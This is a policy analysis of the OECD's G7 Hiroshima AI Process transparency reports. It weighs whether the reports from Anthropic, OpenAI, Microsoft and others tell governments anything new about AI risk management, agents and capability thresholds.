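Supporters of the framework think governments can learn a lot from the developers that report, even though Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies do not. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a 2025 blog post on the first round, makes the boldest claim, that the reports offer policymakers "unprecedented insight into the inner workings of the AI industry". In February 2026 the OECD held an event in New Delhi with Japan's communications ministry, Infosys and Microsoft, where participants discussed how common reporting could support national policy, partly by helping governments learn faster.

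No single supporter sets out the whole argument, but their statements fit together into four premises:

1. Every organisation answers the same questions.
2. Every government can read the answers, at the same time and for free.
3. The answers describe how a whole organisation works, where a system card describes one model.
4. Organisations report again each year, so readers can see what has changed.

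If all four hold, an official with no contacts at OpenAI or Google can find out which risk practices are common, which are rare and which are spreading.

Salesforce, an American business software company that reported in 2025, emphasises the shared questions most. In a 2026 post on the OECD's blog, *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, it argues that a standard baseline lets regulators compare companies. Business at OECD, which represents companies' views to the organisation, also expects the framework to make risk measures easier to compare. Even if individual reports turn out to be hard to compare, shared questions make omissions easier to see. A company chooses the topics of its own publications, so readers may not notice what is missing. The first version of the questionnaire asked every organisation whether it had a programme for detecting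 insider threats, so a company without one had to admit it, give a vague answer or leave an obvious gap.

Public access matters most to governments outside the European Union. CeSIA, the French AI safety centre, points out on the OECD's blog that the framework is both voluntary and public, unlike the EU's AI Act and code of practice. Officials in Tokyo or Ottawa may never see the evidence that a company gives to European regulators, but they can read its OECD report as soon as it is published. The OECD publishes submissions in full without checking their substance, so Salesforce goes too far in describing publication as a move from "trust me" to "show me". A report shows how a company is willing to describe itself in public, which still has some value because employees, customers and journalists can contradict that description.

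The case for describing the whole organisation is that developers often replace a model within months, while staff training, incident records and the process for approving a release usually change more slowly. In its June 2026 guide for new reporters, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications found that many organisations had added AI risk to their existing risk or quality management, and that some had built a separate framework for AI. At many organisations, senior managers took part in decisions about AI risk. A government deciding whether to ask companies for a separate AI risk process could use this information, which a system card wouldn't contain.

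The premise about repeated rounds has the least support so far. There have been only two rounds, and the OECD rewrote the questions between them. Only 16 of the 31 organisations in the October 2026 batch had reported before. A difference between the rounds could therefore come from new questions or new participants as easily as from new practices. Following one company at a time removes only the effect of new participants.

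Some of the proposed improvements would make trends harder to see. The OECD reports that participants in the first round suggested updating the questionnaire every year to keep up with new risks. However, answers to a changed question can't be compared directly with earlier ones. The Japanese ministry's guide could also make trends harder to see. It lists what organisations might include in their answer to each question, so later reports may look more thorough because their writers had better instructions.

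### The OECD's analysis of the first 20 reports

Supporters' main evidence is the OECD's September 2025 paper by Karine Perset and Sara Fialho Esposito. For each of the questionnaire's seven sections, it describes the approaches that the 20 organisations had in common and some of the exceptions. The OECD calls the results "preliminary insights".

The OECD summarises the findings qualitatively, referring to "many", "most" or "a small number" of organisations without giving counts. Omitting counts was probably sensible for the first version, because the free-text answers varied so much in length. A company that didn't mention a practice might still have followed it, so an exact count would have suggested more precision than the answers allowed. But readers can't tell whether "many" means 8 organisations or 18.

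The OECD also relied on what the organisations wrote about themselves. Its press release opens with the claim that leading developers are taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure, but the reports show only that the developers say they are.

The OECD found that organisations developing highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger additional safeguards. Only four of the 20 organisations were frontier developers (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI), and all four publish their threshold policies anyway.

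The Japanese ministry's guide describes a different kind of threshold, which many organisations use to sort risks into levels such as prohibited, high, medium and low. Some apply their own scorecards and others refer to laws. A company can classify a recruitment tool as high-risk without having a policy on what to do if its model becomes dangerous. An official who reads that many organisations have "thresholds" should therefore check which kind before being reassured.

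Many organisations reported using red-teaming or similar tests. According to the ministry, some also run "purple team" exercises, in which attackers and defenders work together, or use AI tools to supplement human testers. Some bring in outside testers, while others rely on their own staff. The OECD found that larger technology firms had more advanced evaluation methods and paid more attention to risks to society as a whole.

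A government could reasonably conclude that red-teaming is normal among these organisations and ask its own suppliers about it. But organisations can use the term for very different work, from an afternoon spent trying to provoke rude answers from a chatbot to a month of experts testing whether a model will help with cyberattacks.

On incident handling, the OECD found response plans, collaboration within the industry and "a greater willingness to share lessons from failures". The last finding is hard to assess because there was no earlier round of reporting to compare with.

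The ministry's account is more specific. Most organisations answered "yes" when asked whether they use incident reports to identify risks, and the question required no further detail. Many had procedures for responding to incidents, but only some had a specialist team. Several publish incidents in blog posts or transparency reports, while some companies that sell to other businesses inform their customers individually. That last finding is a useful warning about relying on public incident reports, because governments might never hear about incidents handled this way.

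Provenance tools show where content came from and whether AI generated it. Most organisations tell users about AI through their policies or the design of their products. Larger firms were piloting watermarks, cryptographic signatures and content credentials (records attached to a file that describe its origin), but the OECD found that few organisations had adopted them.

This may be the most useful of the four findings, because it identifies a gap. If a government were choosing between a law requiring visible notices and one requiring watermarks, the notice requirement would change little for these organisations, whereas many of them would have to build or buy a watermarking system. The government would still need to find out whether watermarks work well enough to justify the cost.

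The analysis is also useful to governments that buy AI systems. The OECD found that companies with consumer products tend to publish model cards or system cards, while companies that sell to businesses disclose information mainly through contracts. A ministry may therefore get more details from a business supplier by asking for them in its contract than by searching the supplier's website.

### What the 2026 reports add on AI agents

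OECD staff have published two blog posts about the 31 reports that organisations submitted between June and September 2026. The first, dated 23 November, covers who reported and how they manage risk, and the second, dated 1 December, covers AI agents. Both carry a disclaimer that the views are the writers' own.

The OECD designed version 2.0 of the framework partly to keep up with the development of AI agents. Of the 26 organisations that build or deploy agents, some have only a few, for internal research, while at least one has agent features in thousands of product releases. Uses include customer service, legal research, healthcare and online marketplaces.

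| Among the 26 organisations that build or deploy agents | Report it | Don't report it |
|---|---|---|
| Specific practices for identifying risks from agents | 20 (77%) | 6 |
| How agents fit into risk management over a system's whole life | 16 (62%) | 10 |
| Risk assessments of the whole system, beyond the model | 8 (31%) | 18 |

The figure of eight is the most informative of these. An assessment of the whole system covers the work the system supports, the setting in which it operates, and the tools, data and other systems an agent can reach.

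A system can be dangerous even if its model behaves well. Suppose a hospital uses an agent to book appointments. A test of the model might show that it refuses to reveal a patient's diagnosis when asked. An assessment of the system would also check whether the agent's login gives it access to diagnoses, and whether it could cancel a hundred appointments before anyone noticed.

### How a ministry might use the figures

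Suppose a ministry in a country without a frontier developer is drafting guidance for businesses on AI agents, and an official there reads the OECD's December post.

The official first learns where the guidance should concentrate. Most of these organisations already report some way of identifying risks from agents, so the ministry needn't argue at length that agents carry special risks. Far fewer describe examining risks beyond the model itself, so the guidance should explain how to do that. The OECD's post suggests methods including threat modelling (working out in advance how an attacker could misuse a system), reviews of how the parts of the system connect, and analysis of the workflow around the agent.

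The official also learns that this can be manageable for a small business. One of the organisations, a micro-enterprise, checks which connections and other tools each AI tool can reach, and "what it could do without human action". The ministry could turn this into a short checklist for businesses with no AI specialists. It could then read the individual reports to see how other organisations limit, monitor and interrupt their agents, because version 2.0 includes questions about each of these controls.

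There is also a good deal that the official can't infer:

- **How common the practices are among businesses in general.** The 31 organisations volunteered, and volunteers probably take more care over AI risk than other businesses do. If 31 percent of them describe assessing the whole system, the share elsewhere is likely to be lower, but the figures can't show by how much.
- **Whether the other 18 organisations neglect the wider system.** The OECD counted organisations that described such an assessment. Some of the others may carry one out and not have mentioned it.
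- **Whether the practices work.** An organisation can describe a thorough assessment that misses the most serious problem, or one that its staff rarely carry out.
- **How capable the agents are.** The figures don't show how long an agent can work unattended, what it can do in that time or how often it exceeds its instructions.
- **Whether practices are improving.** The first version had no question about agents, so there is no earlier figure to compare with.

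The first of these limits matters most if the ministry wants to quote the numbers. It could fairly write that 8 of 26 reporting organisations describe assessing the whole system, but not that 31 percent of companies do so.

The ministry would also need other sources. *Agentic AI in Organisations*, a separate OECD study based on interviews with people who develop and deploy agents, covers human oversight and how agents interact with each other. Interviewers can follow up on vague answers, which isn't possible with a questionnaire.

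### Whether pooled figures describe frontier developers

The main objection to the OECD's figures is that they combine data from very different organisations. The 31 reporters include Anthropic and OpenAI, but also a preparatory school and at least one micro-enterprise. The OECD's December post describes them all as "developing and using the most advanced AI systems", so a hurried reader could assume the percentages describe frontier AI developers.

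The numbers support the objection. Four of the 31 are frontier developers, and all four build agents, so they account for 4 of the 26. The 8 organisations that describe assessing the whole system could include all four frontier developers or none of them. The same is true of the 20 with specific practices, since all four could be among the 6 without them. Based on the published totals, the rate among frontier developers could be anything from 0 to 100 percent on both measures.

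A figure of 0 would be surprising, given how much these companies publish about testing their agents. But that inference relies on those publications, and the OECD's percentages add no evidence for it.

The same totals are much more informative about the other 22 organisations. Between 16 and 20 of them (73 to 91 percent) report specific practices for agent risks, and between 4 and 8 (18 to 36 percent) describe assessing the whole system. The pooled figures are therefore a fairly good guide to the ordinary businesses in the group.

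Supporters can reply that version 2.0 fixes this, because each organisation now states its role. Participants in the first round had asked for separate tracks for different roles. With roles recorded, the OECD or anyone else who reads the 31 reports could count each group separately.

The OECD's analyses make only limited use of such distinctions. In 2025 the OECD contrasted larger technology firms with other organisations and linked capability thresholds to developers of highly capable models. This was helpful, but size is a poor proxy for being a frontier developer. Bogen and colleagues list both Amazon and Hitachi as large under the OECD's classification, but only Amazon is a frontier developer. The three agent figures from 2026 all use the same total of 26 and aren't broken down by role, although the OECD does mention the micro-enterprise to show that assessing the whole system isn't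 limited to large firms.

A breakdown by role would help, but it wouldn't isolate frontier developers either. A company that trains a small model for one industry can call itself a model developer, as OpenAI can. A company like Microsoft could select several roles and might appear in every group. The OECD would need a narrower category, such as developers that have published a frontier safety framework, or it could report on the four companies by name.

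The companies might not welcome a separate count for frontier developers. According to the OECD, participants in the first round strongly objected to any ranking of reports, because it could penalise honesty and discourage organisations from taking part. A statement that two of four frontier developers assess the whole system would lead readers to look for the other two. This may be a reason to prefer pooled figures, but it is a weak one because the reports are already public under the companies' names. A separate count would only save readers some work.

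Until the OECD publishes such a count, an official interested in frontier AI is better off reading the four reports than relying on the percentages. The longest report in the first round was 60 pages, so reading all four would probably take a few days at most.

The objection matters less to a government mainly concerned with its own businesses. Most companies in Japan or Canada use AI that someone else has trained, so reports from other deployers are relevant to them. According to IT-Online, when the OECD launched version 2.0, its deputy secretary-general, Yasushi Masaki, argued that hearing from a broad range of organisations would help industries and firms of all sizes adopt AI.

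## The view that the reports mostly restate public material

An organisation could answer all 39 questions in the framework's first version without publishing anything new. Sceptics think this is roughly what the frontier developers did. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI already had safety policies and system cards on their websites when the OECD opened the framework, and the rules required them to leave out confidential material. The reports could therefore add only what a company was willing to make public but hadn't yet published.

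The OECD said the first 19 reports offered "unprecedented transparency" into how leading developers manage risk. If the sceptics are right, this is wrong about the companies that matter most to a government without a frontier developer. An official in Ottawa who wants to know how OpenAI handles risk could then read OpenAI's website instead of the OECD's.

### The Brookings and CDT review

The most detailed evidence for the sceptics comes from a January 2026 review by Bogen and colleagues for Brookings and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT). They read the 24 reports the OECD had published by late November 2025. They also ran a survey with 110 responses and interviewed people who had designed the framework, members of civil society groups, and staff at major developers and deployers. They don't say how many interviews they held.

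The survey respondents were recruited through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels. This was a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to reach, and researchers were the largest group. About half of the respondents knew of the framework but not its details. A sample like this can't show how common an opinion is, though it can turn up useful ones.

That weakness hardly affects the sceptics' case, because the findings about links come from the reports themselves, which anyone can read. A bigger limitation is that the reviewers don't show how they classified each report. Their appendix lists each report's length and the organisation's size, but not how heavily the report relied on links.

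The review also discloses ties to companies whose reports it covers. Google, Microsoft and Amazon are general, unrestricted donors to Brookings, which states that donations did not influence the findings. One of the ten authors, Joshua Meltzer, contributed while at Brookings and had moved to Amazon Web Services by the time the review came out. These ties are less worrying because the reviewers criticize the large developers' reports most sharply. However, they don't name those developers, while they do name TELUS Digital for its "not applicable" answers.

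About a third of the 24 reports linked extensively to outside pages, and a similar share often referred readers back to the organisation's own earlier answers. Some organisations used links to add detail to an answer, while others used them in place of one. Larger companies, which have more public documentation to link to, generally linked more.

The reviewers describe two approaches among developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on. Some wrote at length about governance but relied on their own published documents, such as system cards, and were vague about how their policies work in practice. Others gave short, uniform answers that mainly referred readers to other sources. The reviewers find it paradoxical that the companies best able to answer in detail, and under the most public scrutiny, may give less detail.

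The form allowed either approach. In *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, a comment for the news service MLex, Hersey (2025) attributed the wide variation between reports partly to the unstructured questionnaire.

Still, counting links is a rough test of the sceptics' claim, because a company can restate an old policy without linking to it, or link to a page that supports a new statement. A better test is to trace where the content of individual answers came from.

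### Where the answers came from

The comparison below covers the reports titled *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* from Anthropic (2025), OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft (2025). It does not cover Google's report, so the findings do not apply to Google.

It covers six topics: how companies define risk, their thresholds, red-teaming, incident sharing, model security, and safety research. The first version had no question specifically about thresholds, so the thresholds row uses what companies wrote about them under 1a (how they define risks) and 2b (how test results lead to action).

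"Link only" means the answer just directs the reader to another page. A "summary" restates material the company had already made public. "Possibly new" means the answer contains at least one specific statement that cites no public source and has no obvious earlier one.

| Topic (question) | Anthropic | OpenAI | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk definition (1a) | Link only | Summary, some possibly new | Summary | Not assessed |
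| Thresholds (1a, 2b) | Link only | Summary | Summary | Not assessed |
| Red-teaming (1c) | Link only | Summary | Summary, some possibly new | Not assessed |
| Incident sharing (4e, 4f) | Link, plus one public fact | Possibly new, but general | Summary | Not assessed |
| Model security (2g) | Link only | Summary, some possibly new | Summary, some possibly new | Not assessed |
| Safety research (6a) | Link only | Summary | Summary, some possibly new | Not assessed |

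Twelve of the 18 answers contain nothing that looks new. The other six might, but that number is probably too high, because large companies publish so much that an earlier source is easy to miss. For example, OpenAI mentions in another answer, without citing a source, that a joint board with Microsoft reviews some launches. Microsoft (2023) had already described the board in a statement for Britain's AI Safety Summit.

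None of the possibly new material is about thresholds, the topic on which a frontier developer's answer would matter most. OpenAI and Microsoft summarise their frontier safety frameworks accurately enough to be useful, but the frameworks were already easy to find online.

### Anthropic's 10 pages

Anthropic's report closely fits the sceptics' description. Of its 39 answers, 33 do little more than refer the reader to other pages, usually sections of the company's Transparency Hub, a set of web pages about its safety practices. A typical answer begins "Please see the 'Risk Identification' section of our Transparency Hub". The OECD's PDF version of the report is 10 pages long, and much of that is the text of the questions.

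The remaining six answers are mostly brief:

- a "yes" to the question about using incident reports;
- a statement that Anthropic publishes a system card or an addendum with each model release;
- two sentences on its legal status as a public benefit corporation, with a link to its Responsible Scaling Policy;
- a description of staff training, which includes the Responsible Scaling Policy during onboarding and security and privacy training every year;
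- a mention of an information-sharing agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body;
- a paragraph on how it tells users that Claude is an AI.

The answer about training may have been new. But when asked which of the listed types of safety information it publishes, Anthropic replies, "All of the information listed is included in publicly available documentation." That is a good answer to the question, but it is also close to the sceptics' claim that the reports mostly restate public material.

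Following the links doesn't always lead to an answer either. For red-teaming, Anthropic's Transparency Hub as of 28 August 2025 listed nine techniques that the company "may employ" to assess risks. It named some of the outside organisations that had tested the company's models, including the UK's AI Security Institute and METR, a nonprofit evaluator. It gave no results at that point, so a reader who wanted them had to go on to a system card.

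The question about insider threats, part of 2g, shows the problem more clearly. A company can use a link to avoid answering without leaving an obvious gap, which weakens the argument that a shared question exposes omissions. Anthropic pointed to a section called "Cybersecurity and Insider Threat Safeguards". The August version of the Hub listed six cybersecurity practices, including threat modelling and supply-chain security, but not an insider-threat programme. The Hub did include a requirement that two people approve access to the models, which would make theft by one employee harder.

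Anthropic may well have such a programme, but a reader can't tell from the report or that list. OpenAI and Microsoft, by contrast, each state that they have a dedicated insider-threat team.

### OpenAI's summaries

OpenAI's 30-page report, by contrast, is mostly prose that readers can understand without following the links, although much of the content was already public. In its answer on red-teaming, for example, OpenAI reports that it worked with more than 100 outside testers before releasing GPT-4o. The testers came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them. The answer links to the GPT-4o system card for details.

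On thresholds, OpenAI summarises its frontier safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*. The company must have sufficient safeguards before deploying a model that reaches the "High" level of capability, and before further developing one that reaches "Critical". An official could learn the basic structure of the policy from this summary, but would need to read the framework to find out what counts as High.

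The same answer has some possibly new material about a separate, company-wide process. OpenAI sorts risks into those it can accept, those it has to reduce and those that call for a redesign, escalation or avoidance. This shows that the company manages AI risk through ordinary corporate risk management as well as its frontier policy, but the answer doesn't include the criteria OpenAI uses to separate the three categories.

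The security answer is more informative. OpenAI writes that it gives access to unreleased model weights only to people whose roles require it, and that an independent auditor reviews its security at least once a year. In its statement for the 2023 summit, OpenAI had already described investing in safeguards against insider threats to protect unreleased weights. The report adds some detail on how the company does this, but not enough for an outsider to judge how hard the weights would be to steal.

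OpenAI's answers on incident sharing cite no public source, but they are so general that almost any large software company could have written them, so it hardly matters whether they are new. OpenAI shares information directly with customers and partners, through regulatory disclosures where the law requires them, and through public posts about incidents with a broader impact.

The reports also show signs of haste. Question 6c is about projects that advance AI safety and tools for evaluating risk. OpenAI answers only "See response to question 5b)", but 5b is about labelling and watermarking AI-generated content. Its answer to 6a does cover safety research, so the information isn't missing altogether. The OECD checks that an organisation has answered every question, but this check doesn't catch answers that address a different question.

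### Microsoft's 60 pages

Microsoft's report is the hardest for sceptics to dismiss. It is the longest of the 24 and contains specific figures and cases that go well beyond a summary of policy.

For instance, Microsoft employees submitted 396 cases to the team that reviews sensitive uses of AI in 2024, and 77 percent involved generative AI. One case was Smart Impression, a tool that drafts the summary section of a radiologist's report. During the review, the product team identified a risk that the draft would not match the radiologist's findings. Microsoft therefore left the tool off by default and required a radiologist to approve each draft. It tested the tool on 40,000 reports from more than 100 radiologists, and by the end of the public preview the radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged.

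A ministry of health could use this to see what the company checked and which safeguards it added. Governments are often the customer in this setting.

Microsoft also describes what it learned from security incidents. It says that "No incident-level events in 2024 were a result of AI system malfunctions" and that every incident involved someone trying to misuse its products or get around their security. This would be significant if the account were complete, but Microsoft doesn't define an "incident-level event", so a serious malfunction that it handled as an ordinary bug might not count.

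However, much of this text seems to come from a draft of another publication. In one answer, Microsoft refers to "the Measurement section earlier in this report", but the questionnaire has no such section. In another, it directs readers to "Section 5D", although section 5 has only two questions, a and b. It also reports how much its responsible AI staff has grown since it published its "2024 transparency report".

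Microsoft wrote in its OECD report that it planned to publish its next annual transparency report the following month. The *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) came out in June, two months after the OECD report. Both reports have a nearly identical sentence about the purpose of the company's AI Frontiers lab, but the transparency report lists safety as a goal where the OECD report lists reliability.

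Microsoft's staff most likely reused draft passages from the annual report. If so, the OECD report gave readers some real information early, but they would probably have had most of it by summer anyway.

The possibly new details also reveal little about frontier models. Microsoft's answer on dangerous capabilities summarises its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published two months earlier. Both describe the company tracking the same three high-risk capabilities: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations, and advanced autonomy. The new figures and cases are mostly about products and staff, so they would be more useful to a government that buys Microsoft's software than to one trying to judge how dangerous the next model might be.

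### Links to pages that change

Answering by link also means that a company can rewrite the linked pages at any time, even though the OECD keeps each report online with its original date. Bogen and colleagues warned that this makes it hard to follow an organisation's practices from year to year.

In its first report, from April 2025, Anthropic answered the question on defining risk by referring readers to the "Risk Identification" section of the Hub. In August 2025 that section listed two areas where Anthropic had set capability thresholds: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and autonomous AI research and development.

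By 23 July 2026, Anthropic had rewritten its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy's thresholds now covered chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research in key fields such as AI development. Radiological and nuclear threats came under a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which didn't exist when Anthropic submitted its first report.

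An official who opened the 2025 report that July and followed the link would therefore have read the company's 2026 position as its 2025 answer, with nothing in the report to alert them. Anthropic had also renamed several of the sections that the report cites. For example, "Cybersecurity and Insider Threat Safeguards" had become "Cybersecurity Safeguards".

A company should keep its public pages up to date, and the new Hub is more informative than the old one. But relying on pages that change undermines one of the main arguments for the framework, that readers can compare a company's reports from different years. In 2030, readers will still be able to see from OpenAI's answer on thresholds how the company described its policy in April 2025, but to find Anthropic's description they would need an archived copy of the Hub from the right month.

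The OECD could easily fix this by asking organisations to attach a dated copy of any page they cite in place of an answer. Bogen and colleagues suggest the simpler fix of having organisations answer within the form, even if they have to copy and paste from existing documents.

### Whether version 2.0 brought out more

The answer-by-answer comparison does not cover the four companies' second reports, from October 2026, so it can't show whether they disclosed more under version 2.0. The OECD's published counts don't resolve the question either, because they show how many organisations describe a practice but not how many had already described it elsewhere.

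The new form makes it harder to write a report like Anthropic's first one. An organisation can't answer a list of tick-boxes with a link alone. If a company ticks third-party red-teaming or a means of interrupting an agent, that answer stays unchanged on the OECD's website even if the company later rewrites its own pages. Question 2A, on who can approve a model's deployment and what evidence they need, also goes further than the old questions.

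By 2026, though, the companies had published much more, which left less for the reports to add. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026) sets capability thresholds in five areas, adding loss of control and harmful manipulation to the earlier three. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) sets out tiers of risk for cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It also covers security, incident response, outside experts and who is responsible for managing risk. These are most of the topics in the table above.

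Anthropic had started publishing risk reports every three to six months. In these it assesses the threats from its models and the safeguards against those threats, and explains its decisions about whether to keep developing and deploying the models. An annual OECD report that can't include sensitive information would be unlikely to add much.

The new documents exist partly for legal reasons. Anthropic says its Frontier Compliance Framework is how it complies with SB 53, a California transparency law for frontier developers, and with other regulations. As laws like this require developers to publish more, a voluntary questionnaire on the same topics is likely to contain a growing share of restated material, however well the OECD designs it.

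The answers on deployment authority and AI agents are therefore probably the best places to look for new statements in the 2026 reports. A reader could compare each answer with the company's framework from earlier in the year. If the answer on deployment authority only repeats the framework, the sceptics' view also holds for version 2.0.

### The case for collecting public material

Supporters can accept nearly all of this and still argue that the reports make public information easier for busy officials to find and use. OpenAI's first report lists 12 system cards and addenda and links to policies, blog posts and research papers. Few ministries have someone with the time to read all of these, and even an official who had the time might not know which document to check for the answer to a particular question.

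On this view, the reports serve as a good index to public material, with summaries. Because the companies all answer the same questions, the reports also show gaps that would not stand out on the companies' own websites, such as OpenAI's misdirected answer on safety projects and the lack of a yes-or-no answer from Anthropic on insider threats.

Collected material also allows analysis that no single document would support. The OECD read 20 reports together and found that organisations' approaches to identifying risk were as diverse as the concerns behind them, and that few organisations had adopted provenance tools. These findings could be new even if every answer had been public for years.

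Finally, a company attests that its report is accurate, which it doesn't do for a typical blog post. So OpenAI takes on a little more responsibility for an old claim about protecting its model weights when it repeats that claim in its report.

This reply works well for OpenAI and Microsoft, whose answers bring the material together, but it mostly fails for Anthropic's first report, which leaves readers to collect the material themselves. Anthropic's Transparency Hub already arranges its practices by topic, and the company marks which sections relate to the G7 Code of Conduct. The report adds little beyond matching those sections to the OECD's questions.

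How much time the reports save also depends on what the official wants to know. An official in Ottawa might need to compare how Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. Each company has set out its policy in one or two documents, which are much more detailed than any answer to the OECD. Collecting them takes minutes, so the reports would save almost no time.

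If the same official wants to know about staff training, incident records or the protection of model weights, the relevant sentences may be scattered across a dozen web pages. A single summary is then useful, particularly as a starting point for questions to the company.

This advantage is probably shrinking. An official can now use a good AI research tool to search a company's public documents and draft answers to all 39 questions much faster than by hand. The official would need to check the answers, but could choose the questions and repeat the exercise whenever a policy changed. The company's attestation and its own judgment about which of its documents answers each question would still be missing, and these may be more lasting reasons to have the company fill in the form itself.

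Bogen and colleagues seem to accept that collecting existing material is worthwhile, since they advise copying and pasting it into the reports. They object less to the large developers repeating themselves than to some of them repeating too little for their reports to stand on their own.

### Companies that had published less

The sceptics' argument is strongest for companies with a lot of public documentation, which most reporting organisations don't have. Companies that have never published a system card can't link to one in their answers, and Bogen and colleagues found that smaller organisations, which had fewer existing documents, tended to answer more directly and in context.

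Length is a crude guide, but Bogen and colleagues' page counts show how little it has to do with a company's resources:

| Reporter in 2025 | Pages |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | 60 |
| OpenAI | 30 |
| Google | 28 |
| KYP.ai (Germany, medium-sized) | 27 |
| Amazon | 23 |
| MGOIT (Romania, fewer than 10 employees) | 22 |
| Nine Japanese companies | 10 to 18, with a median of 15 |
| Anthropic | 10 |

MGOIT's report was more than twice as long as Anthropic's, though MGOIT has a tiny fraction of the staff. Some smaller developers wrote detailed, audit-style reports that cited several standards, apparently to show that they were more mature than their size suggested. Others mixed useful content with promotion, and tended to be detailed on testing, where they had technical strengths, and thin on governance.

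Eight of the nine Japanese organizations that reported are large companies, so they don't fit the pattern for small ones. But they probably had less public material on AI risk than OpenAI or Microsoft did, at least in English. The reviewers found that telecommunications and IT services firms, a group that includes NTT, KDDI, NEC and Fujitsu, wrote methodical reports about how they had added AI to their existing risk management. Those firms described ethics committees, security procedures and legal reviews, but wrote little about risks specific to frontier models.

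Nobody seems to have compared these companies' answers with their earlier publications, so the idea that their reports add more is plausible but untested. Japanese companies also publish a lot in Japanese, so an answer that seems new to someone who reads only English may already be public.

If the idea is right, the reports add the most new information about the companies that governments could most easily question directly. Japan's officials can already phone NEC or invite it to a meeting, and Yoshinaga's account suggests that it would cooperate. They have much less influence over Anthropic or OpenAI, whose reports are most likely to repeat what is already public.

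The new material is more useful to readers in other countries. A Canadian agency considering a Fujitsu product has no special access to the company and may not read Japanese, so 17 pages in English on how Fujitsu manages AI risk could be the best public account available to it. Reports from many of the 2026 newcomers, such as Malt and Jus Mundi, may also be the best accounts available, since these companies are unlikely to have published much about AI risk before.

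## The view that the framework serves companies and common standards first

Supporters and sceptics both judge the reports by what outside readers learn from them. A third view is that the framework's main purpose was always to help companies manage risk better and to make different countries' rules more alike, rather than to inform governments about frontier AI. On this view, a report that restates public material could still be worthwhile if writing it led the company to fix something.

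No one seems to have set out this view in full, but some of the OECD's descriptions of the framework support it. In November 2026 OECD staff wrote that publishing the reports aims to build trust, support peer learning and promote international consistency. The OECD also tells organisations that by taking part they can contribute to transparency and accountability, share how they manage risk, and learn from peers. Telling governments what frontier models can do is not among these aims or reasons. The OECD has also promised policymakers insight into the industry, so governments are one of several intended audiences. CSIS's conclusion that Japan cares more about interoperability than about reducing AI risks at home also fits this view.

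### What companies told researchers in Tokyo

The best evidence on why companies report comes from interviews by Ema and colleagues, three academics at Japanese universities. They approached all 19 organisations that had reported by the end of April 2025, and 11 agreed to take part. Seven were Japanese (Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank) and four were American (Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce). The eight that did not included Anthropic and the tiny Romanian firm MGOIT.

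The researchers held the interviews by video in April and May 2025 and spent 30 to 45 minutes on each company. They usually spoke to one or two people who had drafted the company's report. The interviewees spoke as individuals and the researchers kept their answers anonymous, which probably made them franker, but readers can't tell whether a remark came from OpenAI or Rakuten. Some interviews ended before the researchers had asked all their questions, and some companies shared a session.

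On 3 June the researchers presented their findings at a meeting at the University of Tokyo. Most of the interviewees attended, along with academics and government officials. Yoichi Iida of Japan's communications ministry, who played a leading role in the Hiroshima process, gave the opening remarks. The setting was therefore favourable to the framework, although participants objected to a sample ranking of the reports.

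The companies had five audiences in mind:

| Audience | What companies hoped to gain |
|---|---|
| International bodies, such as the G7 and the OECD | Recognition as leaders in responsible AI |
| Ministries, regulators and legislators | Trust, and influence over future rules |
| Business customers and technical partners | Clearer contracts, and clarity about who is accountable for which risks |
| The general public, including shareholders and students looking for jobs | Trust and a better brand |
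| Their own employees | A shared understanding of how the company governs AI |

Ema and colleagues don't report how many companies named each audience, so policymakers could have been the one named most or least often. Companies that wrote for policymakers did so partly to shape regulation and to show that they were ready for it, so officials have reason to read those reports partly as lobbying.

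The intended audience also affects what a report contains. Companies writing for business customers tended to give more technical answers because they expected engineers and compliance officers to read them, while those writing for the public put more effort into readability and familiar examples. Ema and colleagues suggest that each organisation name its main audience at the start of its report. This would take almost no effort, and would alert officials that a report was written for, say, customers.

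The amount of work also varied. Some interviewees had mainly rearranged public information, as the sceptics would expect. Others had to collect new information from inside the company and prepare extra documents. Several Japanese companies found it hard to coordinate the departments involved and explain the exercise to them.

The companies interviewed had to bring departments together, agree on terms and clarify who was responsible for what. According to a summary of the interviews on the OECD's blog, many thought this internal work was just as valuable as the published report.

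If so, the benefit probably depends on how a company fills in the form. Anthropic's first report mostly refers readers to other pages, so the company could have written it without much discussion between departments. Version 2.0 may also reduce the benefit, since ticking a box requires less internal discussion than writing an answer. But a small company reading the new form's lists of practices may discover several it had never considered.

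### One report for several regimes

This view also concerns common standards. CEIMIA, an AI centre in Montreal, thinks governments, standards bodies and companies are producing new rules so quickly that they are causing fragmentation and confusion. Its *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) defines regulatory interoperability as the consistency and overlap of rules across jurisdictions and sectors. If different regimes asked for similar information, a company could prepare it once and use it in several places. Some of the companies in the Tokyo interviews hoped the framework would reduce their reporting work in this way.

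Salesforce makes this argument in most detail in its July 2026 post for the OECD. Businesses in the EU, the United States and Japan use its platform for AI agents, and a multinational customer has to prepare separate compliance documents for each jurisdiction, even if the agent and its safeguards are identical. Salesforce's example is a global bank that automates some processes with agents. As Salesforce describes the rules, the EU requires a record of the system's reasoning that a person can interpret, American regulators focus on whether the system disadvantages some groups more than others, and Singapore's financial regulator applies its own set of principles. The bank must either build to the strictest standard everywhere, which is expensive, or stay out of some markets.

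Salesforce also has a simpler commercial motive. It explained in an earlier OECD post, *Building a responsible AI future*, that business customers require trust and responsibility before they adopt AI. A public report under a G7 label helps reassure them. Both of Salesforce's reasons for taking part are legitimate, but the framework could satisfy them without governments learning anything about frontier models.

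CeSIA's comparison of version 2.0 with EU rules, which the OECD published on its blog, is the most concrete test of the interoperability argument so far. Most of the questions overlap with EU requirements. For instance, the AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system, and version 2.0 includes a question on how organisations do this.

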